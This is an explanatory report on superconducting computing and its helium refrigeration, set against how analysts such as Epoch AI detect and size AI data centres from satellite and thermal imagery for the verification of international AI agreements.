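# Observable signatures of cryogenic facilities for superconducting computing

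## Superconducting computers, helium refrigeration and what outsiders can observe

Superconducting computers have circuits that carry current without electrical resistance. They use far less energy per operation than ordinary silicon chips, but they work only at about 4 kelvin (K), or −269 °C. Keeping them that cold requires a refrigerator, usually one that circulates helium, and the refrigerator uses far more electricity than the circuits. Laboratories and start-ups have made working superconducting chips, but nobody has built an AI data centre from them.

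Superconducting computing matters for AI governance because some proposals for international limits on AI training rely partly on finding large data centres by their power supply, cooling equipment and construction work. A superconducting computer that did the same job with much less electricity would remove some of that evidence, though its helium refrigeration might provide new evidence. How easily observers could detect such a facility, compared with a conventional data centre, depends on the physics of the chips and the machinery that keeps them cold.

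### Logic built from magnetic pulses

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors separated by a very thin barrier. Most often, the superconductors are niobium and the barrier is aluminium oxide. Current below a threshold, called the critical current, crosses the barrier with no voltage. When the current exceeds this threshold, the junction switches and produces a short voltage pulse. Mustafa and Köse (2026), in *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*, put the pulse at about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) long.

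The area under that pulse, voltage multiplied by time, is always one magnetic flux quantum, Φ₀ = h/2e, or about 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ volt-seconds, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of the electron. A superconducting loop can hold magnetic flux only in whole multiples of this amount, which makes it well suited to storing a bit. *Superconducting circuits without inductors based on bistable Josephson junctions* (2020) describes a scheme in which a loop holding one quantum represents a 1 and an empty loop represents a 0. Circuits that compute with these pulses are called superconducting digital logic.

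The same numbers give the energy per operation. Each time a junction switches, it dissipates roughly its critical current times the flux quantum. For a critical current of 100 microamperes, that is 10⁻⁴ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Mustafa and Köse quote 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which agrees to within about a factor of two. Silicon logic works at much higher voltages. CMOS, the standard transistor technology, represents a 1 or a 0 by holding a wire at a high or low voltage, and the two levels differ by hundreds of millivolts or more. Every change of value charges or discharges the wire and the transistor gates connected to it. Tolpygo (2016) points out in *Superconductor Digital Electronics* that the circuit does not recover the charging energy. The transistors also leak current when they are off.

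The 2020 paper estimates the saving over CMOS at two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the type of logic and the algorithm. The saving also depends on how the circuits are powered. The most widely used family, rapid single flux quantum logic, feeds its junctions through resistors, which give off heat even when nothing is switching. Newer variants replace the resistors with inductors and extra junctions.

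Superconducting computers typically run at about 4 K because their circuits use niobium, which stops superconducting at a little over 9 K and can carry less current as it nears that limit. In *Cryogenics and the use of superfluid helium in high-energy particle accelerators*, Lebrun (2026) gives a practical rule for accelerator magnets, which is to run a superconductor at half its critical temperature or below. Logic circuits are a different use, but the same calculation gives about 4.6 K for niobium, slightly above the 4.2 K at which liquid helium boils at atmospheric pressure. Some materials superconduct at much higher temperatures, but in 2016 Tolpygo knew of no technology for running complex circuits at those temperatures. Ten years later, Mustafa and Köse still give 4 K as the typical operating temperature.

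### Chips and models, but no data centre

Holmes (2026) reports in *Large-scale Superconductor Electronics* that the largest superconducting logic circuit on record has just under a million Josephson junctions. Holmes chairs the cryogenic electronics team for the IEEE's technology roadmap. Silicon chips already routinely had more than ten billion transistors in 2016, when Tolpygo compared the two technologies.

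A large superconducting computer would need far more junctions than that. Holmes estimates that the "data center in a shoebox", a design from the Belgian research centre imec, would take about 5 × 10¹¹ junctions and some five new technologies, and that it is years away. Its densest memory chips would each hold about 500 million junctions, which is some 500 times the present record, or nine doublings. Tolpygo found that junction counts had doubled every four and a half years over the 25 years before 2016, when the record stood near 100,000. The rise to almost a million by 2025 is a doubling roughly every three years. Nine more doublings would take 27 years at that pace, or nine years at one doubling a year, a rate Holmes considers challenging. Neither figure deserves much confidence as a forecast. Tolpygo recalls an earlier study that predicted a petaflop-scale superconducting computer in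 2011. He also doubted that a shortage of money explained the lag, and looked for the cause in the physical limits on how closely engineers can pack junctions and inductors.

Memory is another weak point. Superconducting memory stores few bits per unit area, so many designs use silicon memory, which needs extra circuits to translate between millivolt pulses and ordinary voltages. Silicon processor designs are also hard to adapt. *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing* (2025), a review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes an attempt at a conventional processor core in superconducting logic. Because almost every gate has to wait for a clock pulse, a faithful copy of a silicon design would have needed a pipeline of a hundred or more stages, and the team came to think that an instruction processor was probably the wrong thing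 to build. The review also lists the need to cool to 4 K as a practical obstacle to large-scale deployment.

Superconducting computing hardware exists, but only on a small scale. In October 2026 Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) described a superconducting neural-network chip, the largest so far from its maker, Great Sky. The chip sorted anomalies and predicted disruptions in recorded data from a fusion device in San Diego, at a million samples a second, and in a further task predicted instabilities in simulated data. On 1 December Great Sky announced a partnership with imec to develop chips that join superconducting circuits to CMOS, which the company describes as proofs of concept. Snowcap Compute, a start-up that launched in June 2025 with $23 million, aims at AI data centres more directly; SiliconANGLE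 (2025) reported that it expected a first, "basic" chip by the end of 2026. None of these projects has produced a machine that could train a large model. Mustafa and Köse do not expect superconducting electronics to fully replace advanced silicon, so a future site would probably contain much ordinary room-temperature equipment too.

### What it costs to stay at 4 K

Claims about the efficiency of superconducting devices often leave out the energy used for refrigeration. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reported on a single superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows. Amir added that the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips shrinks considerably once cooling is included.

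Thermodynamics sets a floor under that cost. Suppose a machine removes heat Q from circuits at temperature T_cold, does work W in the process, and releases the total, Q + W, into surroundings at temperature T_warm. The entropy that heat carries is the heat divided by the temperature, and total entropy cannot fall. So (Q + W)/T_warm must be at least as large as Q/T_cold, which rearranges to:

W/Q ≥ (T_warm − T_cold)/T_cold

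Large helium plants usually deliver their cooling at about 4.5 K. With surroundings at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator, one that ran the idealised Carnot cycle, would need (300 − 4.5)/4.5, or about 66, watts of electricity for every watt of heat it removed. At 77 K, where liquid nitrogen boils, it would need about 3 watts.

Real machines need several times the Carnot minimum. Engineers call the actual ratio of electricity used to heat removed the specific power, in watts per watt (W/W). The lecture *Fundamental of cryogenics (for superconducting RF technology)* (2013) puts real plants at 25 to 30% of the Carnot efficiency at 4.2 K, and Lebrun reports 28% for those that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ordered for its largest collider. Dividing a Carnot minimum of 66 W/W by 0.28 gives a specific power of about 235 W/W. Other sources give higher figures. *Cryostat Design*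 (2015) gives 360 W/W, which corresponds to an efficiency of about 20% and is inconsistent with the figure approaching 30% that it also cites. The 2020 paper on bistable junctions assumes 1,000 W/W. For a large modern plant, 230 to 300 W/W seems a fair working range, and the assumption of 1,000 W/W suits smaller equipment better.

Losses occur at every stage. Helium compressors are usually less than 60% efficient, against about 75% for large turbocompressors, according to *Basics of Low-temperature Refrigeration* (2015), and helium turbines usually stay under 82%, against 86 to 91% for turbines that expand air. Heat exchangers need a temperature difference between the two streams for heat to flow, and that difference wastes work.

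Larger refrigerators are generally more efficient. A bigger vessel has less surface for its volume, so proportionally less heat leaks in, and a bigger turbine loses a smaller share of its gas through the gaps around the wheel. A large plant also uses enough electricity to justify the cost of extra heat exchangers and turbines that would never pay for themselves on a small one. The refrigerators for the HERA accelerator in Hamburg ran a cycle with 14 heat exchangers and seven turbines, and needed 280 W of electricity per watt of cooling. A cryocooler, a self-contained unit ranging from bench size to a few racks, has no room for this extra equipment and needs several times as much electricity per watt of cooling.

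At 250 W/W, superconducting logic has to dissipate 250 times less heat than silicon for the same work just to match its electricity use. If the range of two to six orders of magnitude refers to the chips alone, superconducting logic would use more electricity than silicon after cooling at the lower end of the range, and 4,000 times less at the upper end. The junctions are not the only source of heat, so an estimate of a facility's power based on switching energy alone will be too low. Mustafa and Köse mention an 8-bit superconducting microprocessor that runs at 57.2 GHz on 11.2 milliwatts, which a large plant could remove using about 3 watts of electricity. One of the studies that Holmes summarises allows 31 milliwatts, nearly three times as much heat, for a single 10-gigabit coaxial cable running from room temperature down to 4 K.

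### The helium's path round the plant

A helium plant, or cryoplant, circulates the same gas in a closed loop. The gas starts at room temperature in the compressor station, which uses most of the plant's electricity and gives off most of its heat. Screw compressors, similar to those in industrial refrigeration, raise its pressure in stages. At DESY, the German laboratory that housed HERA, one stage takes the helium from 1 bar to 4 and the next takes it to 18. Oil lubricates the rotors, carries away heat and seals the gaps so that gas cannot leak back. After each stage, a water-cooled heat exchanger brings the helium back towards room temperature. Large sites generally cool the warmed water in cooling towers or something similar.

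Oil would freeze in the colder parts of the plant, so it has to be removed from the gas first. Gravity separates most of it, coalescing filters gather the remaining mist into drops, and a bed of charcoal traps the vapour. This leaves less than one part per million of oil in the gas. Lebrun describes the method as a revolution because it let laboratories give up expensive dry piston compressors.

The clean helium then enters the cold box, a vacuum-insulated vessel that holds the heat exchangers and turbines. *Basics of Low-temperature Refrigeration* describes a cycle in which the flow divides there. One stream expands through two turbines, which cool it by extracting energy, and then flows back past the incoming gas and chills it. The other stream, by now below 8 K, passes through a narrow opening called the Joule–Thomson valve, where the drop in pressure turns part of it to liquid. The turbines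 are needed because helium at room temperature warms slightly when it expands through such a valve. The liquid collects in an insulated tank and cools the computer by boiling. The cold vapour returns through the heat exchangers, where it cools the incoming gas, and reaches the compressor inlet near room temperature.

The second helium refrigeration plant at Jefferson Lab, an accelerator laboratory in Virginia, illustrates the hardware involved. *The Continuous Electron Beam Accelerator Facility at 12 GeV* (2024) lists six compressor units, four of 800 horsepower and two of 2,500, totaling about 6 megawatts. Two cold boxes cool the helium to 4.5 K. A third cools it further to 2.1 K for the accelerator, a step that superconducting logic would not need.

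Liquid helium expands about 700 times as it turns to gas and warms to room temperature, so an operator who shuts a plant down needs space to store the gas. Operators usually use steel tanks at around 20 bar, sometimes with insulated tanks for liquid alongside. A closed system's helium inventory is the helium it holds while running. Make-up helium is what the operator buys to replace helium lost through leaks and venting.

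Many small laboratories buy liquid helium instead of running a refrigerator. They let it boil around the experiment and either vent the gas or collect it. Cryomech, a maker of laboratory coolers, says in one of its manuals that a true closed loop loses no helium and needs none added; large plants only approximate this. Open cooling also wastes most of the helium's cooling capacity, since the vapour could absorb about 75 times as much heat while warming to room temperature as the liquid absorbed by boiling. One watt of heat boils off about 1.4 litres of liquid an hour. At that rate, a modest load of 1 kilowatt would use about 33,000 litres a day, close to the capacity of a large transport container. An operator with that load would almost certainly install a plant. An observer could detect open cooling from its regular helium deliveries. A closed system needs a large first fill and then relatively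 little helium, but an observer could look for its machinery.

### Why verifiers look for buildings, and three tests for what they find

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is keeping to the rules, typically by detecting violations. Much of this verification depends on knowing where the computers are. Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre or check its records against its workloads, but they can do neither at an undeclared facility, a computing site that a party to the agreement has not reported.

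Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so a monitor has few places to watch, but AI data centres are getting harder to tell apart from others because developers can increasingly spread a training run over many smaller sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s (Nvidia processors commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity) draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. AI chips are also "not particularly physically distinct". Their cooling might be distinctive, but a determined state could probably hide the difference.

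Electricity use is becoming a less useful clue even without superconducting computers. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips deliver about 1.6 times more performance per watt every year, so a fixed amount of computation needs less electricity each year. A superconducting machine that was a hundred times more efficient, after counting the energy used for cooling, would match about ten years of that trend at once. They still recommend watching both chips and buildings, and superconducting hardware strengthens the case for doing so. They note that US regulators have already had to revise their definition of an AI chip. A register of silicon accelerators might miss other kinds of processor, and outsiders would then have to rely more on evidence from the building.

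A signature is any trace of a facility that an outsider can observe, whether physical, like a cooling tower, or documentary, like a customs record. Its usefulness to a verifier depends on whether anyone can see it, whether it is unusual, and whether it shows what the site is for. What is visible depends on the observer. A satellite can photograph gas tanks in a yard but not a cold box indoors, although a planning application might mention the cold box. If thousands of sites share a trace, searching for it produces a list too long to check. A utility could easily detect the 6-megawatt cluster's power use from its meters, but many factories and ordinary data centres use similar amounts.

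Attribution, or establishing what a detected facility is for, is difficult from helium equipment alone because the equipment has other uses. Accelerators use it on a large scale, and Linde, which builds such plants, also supplies refrigeration for neutron sources and space simulation chambers. Even if an analyst could see a helium plant clearly and knew that few others like it exist, the site could still be a physics laboratory. Distinguishing a computing facility from a laboratory would take evidence from outside the cooling system, such as high-capacity data connections, the names on purchase orders, or a visit.

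## How a conventional AI data centre is recognised: Stargate in Abilene, Texas

Outside analysts are already practised at measuring conventional AI data centres, and Stargate in Abilene, Texas, is one of the best documented. It is the most advanced site in Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. The infrastructure company Crusoe built eight large halls there. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which the non-profit research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, puts the campus at 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computers and their networking equipment. It estimates the computing capacity at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

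Sites like this are visible largely because their chips use so much power in so little space. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) draws over 100 kilowatts in a cabinet a little over two metres tall, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10. Fans and air conditioning can cool a 10-kilowatt rack but not a 100-kilowatt one, so in an AI data centre a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it outdoors. Evaporative cooling towers or air-cooled chillers then release the heat. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which recirculate the same water.

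### Three features and a count of fans

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that in combination separate a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory:

- Cooling equipment: rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators: usually diesel, in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation: in the United States, usually a grey slab carrying boxes and cables. In China a building often encloses it, though cables still come out.

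Analysts usually start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post, and seldom find a site by scanning the landscape for these features. Abilene, for instance, was already in an older Epoch AI database. They then use imagery to narrow the search. After the *New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts examined overhead imagery of Madison County, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognised buildings like those Amazon had built in Indiana.

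Once Epoch AI's researchers have the right building, they look hardest at the cooling. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the equipment that removes the heat indicates how much power the building can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a member of the team, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they want to know the power first because they can work out computing capacity and cost from it. He added that direct information about power is often scarce.

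The method needs images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, sharp enough to show individual fans. At Abilene they show rows of chillers with 24 fans each. Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from its type and from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Two formulas turn the result into power:

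IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from things other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for a different value.

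Another formula converts power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI uses a server overhead of 1.53 to cover the ordinary processors and other parts that share a server with the GPUs, and an IT overhead of 1.14 to cover switches and management machines elsewhere in the building. It derived both numbers from Nvidia's specifications and reference designs. If a site's chips are undisclosed, Epoch AI infers the type from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. It then adds up the chips' peak performance on 8-bit arithmetic and divides the total by the performance of one H100.

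One Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power. Dividing that by 1.14 and 1.53 leaves about 59 MW for the GPUs. Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 GPUs, which works out to about 1.2 kW per GPU. Epoch AI estimates the building's capacity at 127,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 2.5 per GPU.

Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power per building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its models of cooling and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. Eight buildings at 147 MW would use 1.18 gigawatts (GW), in line with the 1.2 GW planned for the campus. Much of this evidence comes from company statements. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, and in September 2026 Oracle told investors that six finished buildings represented 618 MW, which is six times 103. Since Crusoe and Oracle are partners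 in the project, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

### How far to trust the numbers

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a cleaner test of the cooling model. Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for one building there from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A permit document gives the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion treats 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, within 1% of Epoch AI's figure.

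That result checks only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, well under half the heat the seven towers could remove. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may serve more than one building. An analyst using only the fan count and the standard overheads would have greatly overestimated the computers' power.

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other reference value, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. But the team had tuned the model on the same reference data after first finding larger errors,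 so this range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook rows of fans on air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. That figure exposed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

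Some data centres have no obvious outdoor fans for the model to count. The standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre is one example, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as power densities rise. That may be right for GPUs and their rivals, but a large AI facility without conspicuous outdoor cooling is possible today.

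Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the missing capacity may be in places the team has not yet examined, because it deliberately started with the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and with those that opened in 2024 or later. The 46% is therefore not a detection rate. However, Epoch AI says that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

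### Finished buildings and running computers

An ordinary satellite photograph can show that a data centre looks complete, but not whether its computers are switched on. Epoch AI's timeline for Abilene relies on modest clues such as the vehicles parked outside. In September 2025, neat rows of parked cars beside Building 1 suggested that construction there had ended, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete but had fewer cars outside than Buildings 1 and 2.

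The buildings' appearance misled analysts about how many were operating. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings were operational, with a combined 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which corresponds to two buildings. Epoch AI now dates the start of operations in Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. It extrapolated its November date for the last two buildings from the progress of Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 took seven more months after that.

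Thermal images can help because working chillers and transformers are warm. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, released one of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the image, which has a resolution of 3.5 metres, distinguishes active rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards from dormant ones. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite followed in March 2026. UP42, which resells satellite data, offers SatVu scenes of 4.5 by 3.5 kilometres taken by day or night. The sample image in its catalogue entry, *SatVu*, is a HotSat-2 picture of a data centre in Abilene. Pixels of 3.5 metres should be small enough to separate one bank of chillers from the next, but not to count the fans on a chiller.

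SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors that they can often spot the start of operations days or weeks before a company announces it. This sales claim is plausible, but the Rockdale image shows a site whose location and purpose were already public, so it does not test whether thermal imagery could find an unknown one. Scher and Thiergart suggest searching for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because data-centre chips run and need cooling around the clock.

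SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* describes a thermal drone survey of Abilene in late 2025, in which every heat exchanger on Buildings 1 and 2 was warm. This shows that equipment inside was turning electricity into heat, but a bitcoin mine would warm the exchangers too. SynMax, a commercial analysis firm, therefore overstated the result when it called it definitive evidence of live AI workloads. It knew about the Nvidia chips from Crusoe's announcements, not from the survey. The survey also did not establish when the buildings opened. SynMax repeated an industry database's claim that both came online on 31 July 2025, while Epoch AI considers Building 2 fully operational only from late December.

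### Checking official claims in Ajman and Memphis

Satellite imagery is most useful for checking specific claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data centre that Khazna, a developer, is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by the phrase, as the paper acknowledges. In October 2024 the company had also promised that the data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for the initial phase alone.

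The study's other case is Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's company xAI built. Three substations are visible in the October 2025 image the author used. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 MW for two of them, and the author inferred about 150 MW for the third because it was roughly as large as the 150 MW one. The total agrees with the utility's statement that xAI would receive 300 MW, but that statement came out months before the image, so this was a consistency check and not a prediction. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which includes 300 MW but would also fit sites of quite different sizes.

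The clearest example of imagery exposing a broken rule is the case of the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus. Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Burning gas also releases nitrogen oxides, which can be detected from space. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that NASA's TEMPO instrument detected them from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site. The plant is about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre, across the state line in Mississippi. TEMPO measures the air over the contiguous United States every hour, but each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the method suits large emitters. In July 2026 the computers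 at Colossus 2 needed nearly 1 GW.

The Federation of American Scientists study, whose author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, argues that satellite photographs are better suited to monitoring known data centres than to finding new ones, which they do poorly because the buildings can look too generic. Chillers and substations are sometimes indoors, especially in hot countries, and a nearby substation may serve another customer. Smaller data centres can occupy existing offices or industrial buildings, where the usual features may not appear.

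### Why detection weakens below about 10 megawatts

Proposals for limits on AI training need an estimate of the size below which observers start to miss facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They reason from the cooling equipment that a site of each size would normally have and how common that equipment is on other buildings.

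| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Typical cooling | Same equipment on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², and 43% of larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Packaged units on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

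A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a bank of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. A chiller beside a mid-sized building is ordinary, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. But the type of equipment is only a rough guide. Abilene uses air-cooled chillers at a scale of hundreds of megawatts, and they stand out because there are so many of them.

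The direct evidence for the threshold is thin. It comes from a classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Detection could begin to fail anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, because the sample had no data centres in that range. A classifier that finds every data centre could still flag many factories by mistake, which a search has to avoid. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies, or anyone making more effort, might detect smaller facilities. They also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They do not think observers could rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

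The number of candidates grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records do not shorten the list much, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load day and night. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10 GW.

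### Estimates that depend on the chips being GPUs

Counting fans could still give a rough estimate of a superconducting site's total electricity use, since a helium plant must also release its heat outdoors. The error would come from using that total to infer how much power the computers use. With a peak PUE of 1.4, IT equipment accounts for about 71% of a facility's power. At a specific power of 250 W/W, the superconducting circuits would account for only about 0.4% of the electricity needed to run and cool them. Ordinary silicon memory and networking equipment would use more electricity, but nobody can yet say how much.

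Estimating computing capacity from power would produce a larger error. Abilene uses about 1.15 kilowatts of facility power per H100-equivalent, so an analyst using that rate would estimate that a 12 MW site has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the site held a superconducting machine a hundred times more efficient than Abilene, including the energy used for cooling, it would have about a million, as much as the whole Abilene campus. The hundredfold gain is an assumption chosen to show the size of the error, not a forecast. The 10 MW threshold is also affected, because it depends on how much heat a building gives off and corresponds to 10,000 H100-equivalents only if the chips are about as efficient as an H100.

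A 12 MW site would also need a much smaller substation and fewer backup generators than a gigawatt campus. If it burned gas, its exhaust would be far harder for an instrument like TEMPO to detect. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests estimating capacity from the rows of racks that can be seen in photographs of unfinished foundations. This method works only if each rack holds about as much computing power as the analyst expects.

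Thermal images would also become harder to interpret. In a GPU hall, warm chillers are good evidence that chips are working. Heat leaks into a superconducting machine even when no circuit is switching, so keeping it cold between jobs would require running the compressors. Warm cooling towers would then show that the refrigerator was on, but not whether the computer was in use.

Evidence of construction depends much less on the chips. Land clearing, roofing and permits for diesel generators would still show that someone was building a facility with a large power supply. But an analyst who found a small hall with cooling towers, a compressor building and a row of helium tanks might well classify it as an industrial plant, because Epoch AI's three features are based on GPU sites and do not include helium equipment.

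## A superconducting equivalent of a gigawatt AI campus: imec's design scaled up

The hundredfold efficiency gain in the previous section was an assumption. imec has published enough about its "data center in a shoebox" to replace that assumption with an estimate, although the estimate depends on imec's own projections for hardware that nobody has built. A superconducting site with the computing capacity of the Abilene campus would probably need a few tens of megawatts, compared with more than a gigawatt today. That is still above the threshold of 10 MW or so below which observers start to miss data centres. A site with a third of Abilene's capacity could fall below that threshold.

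### A computer at two temperatures

Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at imec give the fullest technical description of the machine in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* (2024). The basic component is a processing unit made of several stacked chips. The main chip covers 144 square millimetres and holds more than 400,000 small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. The logic runs at 30 GHz, against 2 GHz for the silicon technology they compare it with. They calculate a peak of about 2.45 petaFLOP/s, or 2.45 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. An H100 reaches 0.99 petaFLOP/s in the same format.

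Memory determines much of the layout. Memory built from Josephson junctions stores about 4 megabytes per square centimetre, roughly a hundredth as much as ordinary on-chip memory. The designers therefore use it only for caches and keep most of the data in DRAM, the standard main memory of ordinary computers, cooled to 77 K. Rambus' *The Case for Cold DRAM in the Data Center* had proposed this combination because no suitable memory worked at 4 K.

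A blade holds an eight-by-eight grid of 64 processing units at 4 K, which share 2 terabytes of DRAM at 77 K. Thin copper wires carry data between the two temperatures across a bridge of glass, which conducts heat poorly. *System Modeling for Advanced AI Superconducting Hardware* (Malavipathirana and Perumkunnil, 2025) also shows optical modulators on the blade, which would let it exchange data as light.

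In June 2024 imec described a stack of 100 such boards that would fit in the footprint of a shoebox and perform 20 exaFLOP/s (20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in BF16. It would give off 1 kW of heat at cryogenic temperature and need 500 kW of "equivalent room temperature power". Each board would need about 82 processing units to deliver its share of 200 petaFLOP/s. That is more than the 64 Kundu and colleagues modelled, but within their limit of about 100 per blade.

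### What imec has made

So far imec has made components and a fairly simple circuit. Hodges, Josephsen and colleagues (2024) reported working versions of the three main building blocks, which are wires, Josephson junctions, and the capacitors that help distribute power. All three use niobium-titanium nitride instead of niobium because it withstands the 420 °C of normal chip manufacturing, whereas niobium circuits must stay below about 200 °C.

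In September 2026 imec announced a circuit with three layers of wiring, some of it only 30 nanometres wide, and 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, according to Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density*. The shoebox design needs 16 layers and 400 million junctions per square centimetre, about 100 times the density imec has reached. *From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026) reports that imec plans to reach five or seven layers of wiring by 2030 and to stack whole boards only late in that period. imec's new partnership with Great Sky will not directly help it meet the design's requirements, because Great Sky makes a different kind of chip, an analogue neural network that communicates with single photons.

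The target density may not be enough either. At 400 million junctions per square centimetre, a 144-square-millimetre chip holds about 580 million. Kundu and colleagues give around 8,000 junctions for each multiplying circuit, so 400,000 circuits would need 3.2 billion. Either the unit needs five or six layers of computing chips where the paper describes one, or it will be slower than projected. Extra chips would take up space and cost money, but an observer would still see a helium plant of about the same size, because the heat depends mainly on how many operations the machine performs.

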